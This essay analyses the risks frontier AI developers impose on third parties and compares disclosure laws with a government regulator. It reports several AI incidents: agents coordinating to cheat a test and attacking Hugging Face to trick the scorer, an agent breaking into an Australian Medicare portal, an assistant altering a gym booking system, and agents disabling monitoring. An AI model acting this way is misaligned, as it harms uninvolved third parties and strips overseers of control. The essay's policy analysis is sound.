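# Who Should Decide on the Risks AI Developers Impose on the Public, and What Legislation Can Enforce

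## The decisions at issue and who takes them now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. US bills often cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their work exposes other people to risks ranging from stolen data to, by some accounts, the end of human control over AI. As of December 2026, the developers still make most of the decisions about how much of this risk to take. Legislators in the United States and Australia are debating whether developers should make these decisions, who else could, and what a law can force any of them to do.

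One danger is misuse, as when somebody asks a model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Another is a failure of alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. In an example from ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, an AI assistant assigned to book gym classes altered the gym's booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user got the booking but had not approved the method, and the assistant could not undo what it had done. A more serious possibility is loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's or user's control and nobody can readily stop it.

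Developers describe how they plan to handle all this in a safety framework, a published document stating which dangers the company tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and found that all nine include a duty to write such a document. California, New York and Illinois have put versions of this duty into law.

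### Who gains and who loses

Third-party risk is risk borne by people who neither made the decision nor agreed to it. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list, for example, had neither built the assistant nor asked it for anything. If a model works, the developer gains revenue and a lead over its rivals, but much of the possible loss falls on third parties.

Some invented figures show why this matters even when the developer is careful and honest. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring everyone else benefits worth $3 billion, with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the total gain, so the release is a bad bargain for society as a whole. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion. Its own expected loss is therefore $1 billion, against a profit of $2 billion,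 and if it looks only at its own accounts it goes ahead. (This also supposes that a court would make the company pay everything it has, which is generous.)

Developers are also exposed to the risks they create. An accident would lose them customers and damage their reputation, and their staff live in the same world as everyone else. Outsiders also share in the benefits of AI. This narrows the gap between private and public interest but doesn't close it. In the worst cases, the developer would suffer along with everyone else, and the problem is mostly that the public did not consent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the companies themselves tell governments that success in building superintelligence carries a good chance of ending human life. He compares this to Russian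 roulette. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at 1 in 4. His figure is a personal judgment rather than a measurement, but he is one of the people taking these decisions, and the people exposed to the risk had no vote on whether 1 in 4 was acceptable.

A developer that imposes risk on third parties is not necessarily doing wrong. Airlines impose some risk on people who live under flight paths, and few people would ground all aircraft for that reason. But because the risk falls on others, the developer's willingness to take it does not establish that it is worth taking.

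### Six acts in one decision

To speak of a company "deciding on risk" runs together several acts, and different people could perform each of them:

1. Naming the dangers that count, for instance biological weapons but not unemployment.
2. Estimating them: how likely each one is, and how bad it would be.
3. Setting the risk tolerance, the level of risk that whoever has the authority treats as acceptable.
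4. Checking the evidence, that is, finding out whether the estimates are sound and the safeguards work.
5. Permitting or stopping the activity.
6. Paying for harm if it comes.

Most of this list is ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages that the established standards broadly share. An organisation plans, which includes setting the criteria for acceptable risk; identifies what could go wrong; analyses likelihood and consequences; evaluates the result against its criteria; and mitigates until the risk is acceptable. These stages describe how one organisation handles its own risks, so they need some adjustment for a dispute about authority. Mitigation is mostly engineering, which the developer is best placed to do, and the dispute is over who judges when it has done enough. Checking is listed separately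 because it matters a great deal whether the checker works for the company. Paying for harm is not among the five stages. The paper leaves out risk transfer because moving a loss to somebody else does not reduce it, which is true of the transfer itself, but whoever expects to pay has a reason to take care over everything else on the list.

Splitting the decision up also shows that different parts of it could go to different bodies. A legislature could name the dangers and let the company decide how much risk to tolerate, or it could set that limit itself and let a private body check the evidence. The United States already divides the decision, though unevenly.

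### One model, from training to release

Suppose a US developer begins training a model in 2026. Before training starts, the company's safety framework already lists the dangers it will test for. Legislators have had some say in which dangers are covered. According to CSIS, every US bill it examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control, and cyberattacks, and most add loss of control. The bills typically count a risk as catastrophic if one incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The European Union also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Within these categories, the developer chooses the scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

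The same document implicitly sets the company's risk tolerance. When the company specifies which test result will trigger a safeguard, it decides how much risk it will accept without that safeguard. Company officers make this choice and can revise it.

The company then begins training, without needing anyone else's permission. A modern model learns partly by attempting tasks, such as running code or searching for information, and receiving a reward when it succeeds. Developers usually confine this activity to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the model's actions can affect. The model is therefore already acting in a small way months before any customer sees it, and whether its actions affect anything outside the sandbox depends entirely on how well the sandbox works.

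The developer next uses the finished model internally. Engineers use it in their own research, and testers try to estimate how dangerous it is, often with safeguards turned down to learn what it could do at its worst. The developer's staff do most of the estimating and decide when a test has become too risky to continue. Some models never go beyond this stage, so the public may never hear of them.

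Outsiders have a larger role at release, although the company decides whether to publish the model. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have voluntary agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluates their models before publication. The scheme for early government access that the White House set up in June 2026 is also voluntary. California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside auditor, while Illinois, as CSIS notes, requires the audit.

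The federal government has made exceptions to that last rule. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to cut off people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The episode shows that the government can stop a release when it is worried enough, though no statute defines when a model is too dangerous to release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme, which is a little strong for one directive and one request.

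If the hypothetical model then harms someone, that person initially bears the loss. The developer pays if it chooses to or if a court orders it to.

### Two incidents from 2026

Both of the year's best-documented cases began before release, in the part of this sequence where outsiders have least say.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, chiefly a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they examined the records. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. Without instructions from any human to attack anyone, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which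 hosts AI models and datasets. Judging by the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own first alert to 19 July, three days after that disclosure, and states that the events did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data. The incident did disrupt OpenAI's own work, since it locked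 away the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training. But Hugging Face had to repair its systems after a test it had no part in and stood to gain nothing from.

OpenAI had chances to stop testing earlier. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant, and testing resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed several signals. Only OpenAI had the power to permit or stop the testing, and the people who held that power lacked information that their colleagues had.

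The checking afterwards was more open than it had to be. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, according to OpenAI (2026), and three outside researchers spent a total of six days on the premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and Redwood took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the merits of its planned remedies. Greenblatt calls OpenAI's provision of transcripts an excellent precedent, which seems fair. But OpenAI was not obliged to provide them, and the agreement excluded the questions a regulator would probably have asked first.

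The second incident happened before the first but became public later. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced this in September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported his statement that the agent had reached non-public files but, as far as anyone knew, no personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that his deputy called the impact "relatively minor", and nothing since has contradicted him.

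The delay angered the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company wrote to the Australian authorities 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to its need to validate the facts. In October an OpenAI executive conceded to a parliamentary committee that the response had fallen short. Infobae's *Australia obligará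 a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he also said the company now monitored its tests in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell a victim, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes the government's plan for such a law and for a new regulator. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's report, says the federal police confirmed that they had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. It predicts no consequences for OpenAI.

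Neither incident comes close to the thresholds for catastrophe in the US bills. Together they are fairly good evidence of how the danger is distributed, though weak evidence of its size.

### Compliance and adequacy

OpenAI's conduct in July raises separate questions of compliance and adequacy. Compliance is whether a developer follows its own safety framework, in this case OpenAI's rules for testing. Adequacy is whether the framework, if followed, reduces risk enough.

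A developer that complies with its own framework may do less to protect the public than one that breaches its framework. If one developer's framework commits it to an afternoon of testing for biological-weapons knowledge, and it completes that testing, it has complied fully but the public is hardly safer. A rival that promises three months of testing and stops after two has probably done far more to find the danger, even though it is in breach. A law that punishes only broken promises would penalise only the rival, and it would give every developer a reason to promise less.

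The Hugging Face case appears to involve both inadequate rules and a failure to follow them. OpenAI says it deliberately tested its models with fewer safeguards than it gives models in public use, to learn what they could do. An inspector checking compliance in June might have found that this choice followed the company's rules. If so, the fault lay in the rules, which relied on sandboxes that the models could get out of. The failure to act on the warnings of late May looks more like a failure to follow the company's own procedures. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. That conclusion explains the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't establish how far the company departed from its own rules or how far the rules were at fault.

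Compliance is much easier to enforce than adequacy. An outsider can compare a document with a company's logs without judging how dangerous AI is. Judging adequacy requires assessing the risk itself, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to do that for frontier models. Someone must also decide how much risk to tolerate. This may be why lawmakers have mostly kept to compliance. ARI claims that no existing law, and no proposal before its own, requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The group was about to publish a rival plan when it wrote this, and proposed legislation has changed since the summer. But its claim does fit the state laws, which mainly require developers to disclose their precautions. ARI adds that over two years each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own commitments, and that no external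 standard prevented this.

### The political situation in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities from January as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Several federal bills are in circulation, and the sponsors of one, the FRONTIER Act, may split over a rewrite. CityNews reports no consensus on which core ideas a final law should include or on whether it should preempt, or displace, state law on the same matter. Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds that Congress needs to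 override a veto. A federal statute in the next two years will therefore need either his acquiescence or many Republican votes, and so far only some Republicans have endorsed proposals to slow AI development.

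## The case for leaving decisions to developers, with disclosure

Under this view, developers keep making the decisions they make now, and the law requires them to tell the public how they make them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a version of this approach.

### The argument

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They have the training records, they run most of the tests, and they usually know what the next model can do months before anyone outside hears of it. OpenAI found the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal by going through billions of its own test and training runs, which no outsider had. A regulator would have to get most of its information, and probably many of its experts, from the companies.

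The information also changes quickly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two findings that the state cites in its lawsuit over the attack. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A regulation drafted in September might well have relied on monitoring, and regulators would have learned of the weakness before they finished consulting on the draft. A developer can change its safeguards the week it learns of a weakness, though it may not do so.

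The state laws show that fixed rules can become outdated quickly. Their main technical threshold is 10^26 computing operations, and SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a state department to review the definition every year. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York's legislators replaced their test for a "large" developer before their law took effect. If legislators have to revise the definition of who is covered this often, detailed safety rules would probably become outdated even faster.

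Early rules may also be wrong. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, says that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Disclosure helps with both problems because it produces evidence now and leaves the choice of safeguards open. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, because the evidence only helps if somebody can act on it.

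Publication is supposed to pressure companies to act. Once a company publishes what it will do, its staff, customers, rivals and critics can compare its promises with its conduct and with other companies' promises.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki also argue that a future with widely distributed power is safer (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They compare AI safeguards with the better roads and seat-belt laws that made driving safe enough for general use. But governments wrote and enforced the seat-belt laws, so the comparison supports broad access to AI better than it supports leaving safety to developers.

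### What the three laws require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties begin a year later. The account of SB 315 here is based on the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. On audits, dates and penalties, the bill matches a law firm's summary of the signed act, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

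The three laws share most of their wording and cover the same companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold, counting the computing used in later rounds of training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue must publish some basic facts when it releases the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The penalty clauses for these duties cover only large developers, so the start-up's duties carry no penalty of their own.

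SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets the thresholds that mark a model as dangerous, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the law prescribes no particular standards for any of this. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

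When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public has no right to see the summaries sent to the state, because all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. Both OpenAI incidents arose from internal testing, the stage at which the laws let the public see least.

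Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition covers:

- death or injury after somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or alters or steals them;
- death or injury from a loss of control;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

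Neither of OpenAI's incidents clearly fits this list. Nobody died or was hurt. A state lawyer could try to apply the deception clause to the Hugging Face attack, but would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk rose as a result. The Medicare intrusion seems to fit even less well. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI seems to recognise a gap, since Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company now wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

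Only Illinois requires an outside audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Because the audit covers only compliance, an auditor who considered a framework dangerously weak could still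 confirm that the developer had followed it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Annual |
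| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sets the risk tolerance | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York's act originally set these at $10 million and $30 million, but the legislature amended it to cut them to a tenth of those amounts.

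The last row of the table matters most for the question of who decides. Each law determines which dangers a framework must address by defining catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The company decides how likely such an incident may be before it holds a model back. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without registering, but this differs from a safety licence because the registration form covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts rather than its safety. New York's new AI office can make rules, and the act gives further reporting and publication requirements as examples, but it does not expressly allow the office to set a limit on risk.

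### How a promise becomes enforceable, and how it can shrink

Before these laws, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving its customers. SB 53 requires the company to have a framework and follow it, with a civil penalty if it does not. California's attorney general has to prove only that the company failed to follow its framework, not that anyone was harmed or even that the conduct was dangerous. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against safety staff who report violations.

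This is an improvement over a voluntary promise, and it requires very little expertise from the state. But the company writes its own framework and can change it. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 on a test of weapons knowledge until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. A new model scores 65. If the company releases it without that testing, it has broken its own rule and California can seek a penalty. If the company first raises the limit to 70, the same release on the same day appears to comply. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish the new limit with a justification, which no official has to approve, so the public may learn of the change after the release.

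A company would struggle to weaken a promise secretly, because it must publish a summary of the model's test results by the time of release, a misleading justification could itself break the law, and employees would know what had happened. It can still weaken the promise openly.

Something similar happened at xAI before any of these laws applied. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but a law like SB 53 would have bound it only to the final version.

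A company can also avoid firm promises from the start. Nobody can prove a breach of a commitment to "consider" a pause "as appropriate". The laws make such vague promises more attractive by attaching penalties to specific ones. Anthropic's documents contain a hint of this. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If California would enforce only the newer document, some of Anthropic's public promises were never legally binding.

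### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted categories: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, for a framework that did not mention it, to 100%, for one that met the highest possible standard, and firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. One or two researchers drafted the scores, and two others reviewed them all.

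Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

Low scores are unsurprising because the researchers deliberately used an aspirational benchmark taken from industries with decades of practice. They also scored documents rather than behaviour, so a careless company that writes well could outscore a careful one that writes little. The ranking also deserves some caution. Two other assessments place Google DeepMind above Meta, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, write its framework. The findings about what nearly all the documents lack are more reliable, since anyone can check the frameworks for the missing passages.

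None of the twelve has a risk tolerance that combines the severity of an outcome with its likelihood. OpenAI came closer than most. Its framework counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no probability. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing that harm and one with a 1 in a billion chance would both carry a risk of "severe harm", and readers can't tell from the definition which of them OpenAI would release. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, saying its thresholds there were still exploratory.

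The companies also scored almost uniformly 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input when they set their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind received 10% for referring to relevant research and to information from industry forums, but these sources reflect the views of experts and companies, not the public. A company could consult the public without mentioning it in its framework, but it would have little reason to leave that out. On this evidence, the people exposed to the risk have no documented part in deciding how much of it they bear, and can only read the decision after it is published.

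The study offers some support for disclosure. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. Outsiders could calculate this only because the frameworks were public, and the result undercuts any claim that stronger commitments are impractical. So far, though, comparing companies has not reliably raised standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

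### What companies did under pressure

Anthropic's pledge to pause was among the strongest of these commitments. The May 2025 version of its policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues scored that version at 50%, the joint highest score for such a policy. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The older policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

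Anthropic's position has some merit. If a careful developer stops alone and a careless one carries on, the public may be no safer, and the careless developer gains influence. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and then nobody stops. A pledge that binds a company only while it has a comfortable lead applies only when it is easy to keep. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but even if the law applied to that policy, it would have required only that Anthropic publish the change and explain it.

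OpenAI's conduct later in the year, by contrast, supports leaving decisions to developers. In September, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what its users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). None of the three state laws required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the delay presumably cost it revenue and gave its rivals time. The company saw a problem that outsiders could not have seen and acted on it before any customer was exposed.

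OpenAI's choice to shelve the release is only one decision, though, and the company made it two months after the Hugging Face attack, when California was already investigating. A developer under less scrutiny might have decided differently. Shelving a public release also does not by itself limit internal use. Anthropic withdrew a written promise when competition made it harder to keep, and OpenAI showed restraint that no statute required, so neither case does much to help the public predict developers' conduct from their published frameworks.

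California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test whether outsiders can hold a company to its published promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in November, after his office served a subpoena that included additional questions about cyber incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Los Angeles Times reports. Bonta says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them, remedies that could go far beyond SB 53's penalties. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

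The suit poses a problem for the disclosure view whichever side wins. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that capable models are harder to supervise. Publishing those reports gave the state material it could use, as supporters of disclosure hoped. But other developers may conclude that being candid about their failures is dangerous, and publish less about them.

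### The White House accord

The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 also leaves decisions with developers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles on "super intelligence" in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it.

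On paper the accord goes further than SB 53, which requires neither an auditor nor a board committee. But it has no legal force, and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If a signatory dismissed its auditor or overruled its board committee, nobody could fine it for breaking the accord or get a court order to make it comply. The accord would also give the person Trump names to oversee it no power to compel companies. A signatory that wanted to bind itself could choose to copy the same commitments into its safety framework, and California could then penalise it for breaking them.

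## The case for a government regulator

A regulator with statutory powers, unlike the overseer of the White House accord, could order a company to keep its promises. It could also judge whether those promises were good enough. Supporters want a federal body to set a minimum standard for safety frameworks, check each developer against it and, in the worst case, stop a model, though they disagree most about this last power.

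### The argument

A developer that writes its own safety standard also decides how much safety will cost it. Longer testing delays its revenue, while most of the harm from cutting testing short would fall on other people. The standard can be weak even if everyone acts in good faith, because thresholds for a new technology are uncertain and the people choosing between two defensible ones work for a company that benefits from the looser one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, accepts that developers have the deepest expertise but concludes that they should contribute to the standard, not write it.

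Only a government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction at once. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because a rival might continue while it paused. If one rule bound all the large American developers, none of them would lose ground to the others by obeying it. That would remove most of Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge, but not all of it, since an American regulator can't order a Chinese company to stop training. The argument is therefore strongest while American developers have a clear lead.

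A government also answers to the people who bear the risk. Even OpenAI accepts this principle, arguing in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation (reviewed in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This accountability is loose, because voters choose a president or a member of Congress on dozens of issues, and few will hear what test score makes a safeguard compulsory. But a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons for the final version, and voters can remove the politicians who appointed its officials. Voters have no similar power over the executives who approve a company's safety framework.

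Governments know some things that developers don't, which matters because the case for leaving decisions to developers relied heavily on what developers know. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities. To test whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps are hard, and some of that knowledge is secret. Khan points out that the agencies holding it have no workable arrangements for sharing it with the people who test models, and that the government still lacks the developers' methods and staff. Neither side knows enough alone at the moment, but the government could hire engineers and demand access to models, while a company cannot give itself access to state secrets.

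### ARI's blueprint

ARI would cover any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Congress would name five dangers in the statute:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
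- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control.

The regulator could add dangers to this list but not remove any. For each danger, a developer's published framework would have to explain how the company tests for it, why those tests are sufficient, which results require the company to act, and when it will notify federal authorities. The rules would apply to internal use as well as public release, so they would probably have covered the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

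After receiving the first frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on the developers' own commitments, analysis by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the federal testing body), independent research and examiners' findings. It would consider current industry practice but could set stricter standards. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if better science made it unnecessary, but it could never reduce the public's margin of safety.

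This would affect the imaginary company that raised its limit on a weapons test from 60 to 70 just before a model scored 65. If the federal standard required outside testing for any model above 60, the new limit would be unlawful whatever justification the company published. If the standard started at 75, the company could still loosen its own rule. The minimum would therefore stop developers from going back on their commitments, as ARI claims, only when those commitments are no stricter than the minimum. The regulator could adopt a company's stricter practice in the next cycle and make everyone follow it. A developer that could afford the practice might welcome that, because its rivals would have to pay for it too. Another might keep quiet about what it can do so that the regulator doesn't require it.

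The blueprint contains no figure for acceptable risk. A framework is adequate if it meets the standards in force, and officials decide what those standards require. The decision about how much risk to accept would therefore move from company officers to a regulator, while legislators would set only the list of dangers and the rule against weakening the standards.

Examiners would check both compliance and adequacy. ARI would eventually let private bodies judge compliance, but would always leave adequacy to the government. Federal evaluation teams would test models, which can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing. A standing oversight team, patterned on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect the company's practices and could find, for example, that the company never ran the test.

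Private examiners would enter in phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. For each danger, the government and one accredited private examiner both examine the developer, which chooses the private examiner.
3. For each danger, two accredited private examiners examine the developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Work on a given danger would move to the next phase only after a designated official certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited examiners for it. The government would keep conducting some of the examinations in every phase. This matters most in the third phase, where a marked disagreement between two examiners would trigger a review, because two equally lenient examiners would agree and no review would follow. ARI is not sure that a healthy market for private examiners will appear, and its plan would still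 work without one. It expects to need private help because of the volume of work, not because the government lacks competence. Khan doubts that private help is needed for now. She argues that with about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry.

Developers would also report to the government on how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. They would have to give the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that a human had examined. These reports are meant to show whether AI systems are speeding up AI research so much that models improve faster than the regulator can revise its standards.

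The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part beforehand. An expiry date makes sense because the first rules may prove mistaken, but it would also let opponents end nine years of rising standards just by blocking a vote. ARI would reduce this risk by leaving stricter state laws in force throughout, so the states would not have to start again.

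### OpenAI's evaluation and Anthropic's veto

OpenAI and Anthropic published their proposals eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI would make government evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI had the capacity for it. Before a public release, CAISI would test what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked. It could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

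Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure duty attached. That might still restrain a company, because if executives released a model after a federal finding that it helped people make pathogens, the finding could be used against them in any later lawsuit. But as she says, liability doesn't undo a catastrophe, and disclosure doesn't prevent a release that the evaluators warned against.

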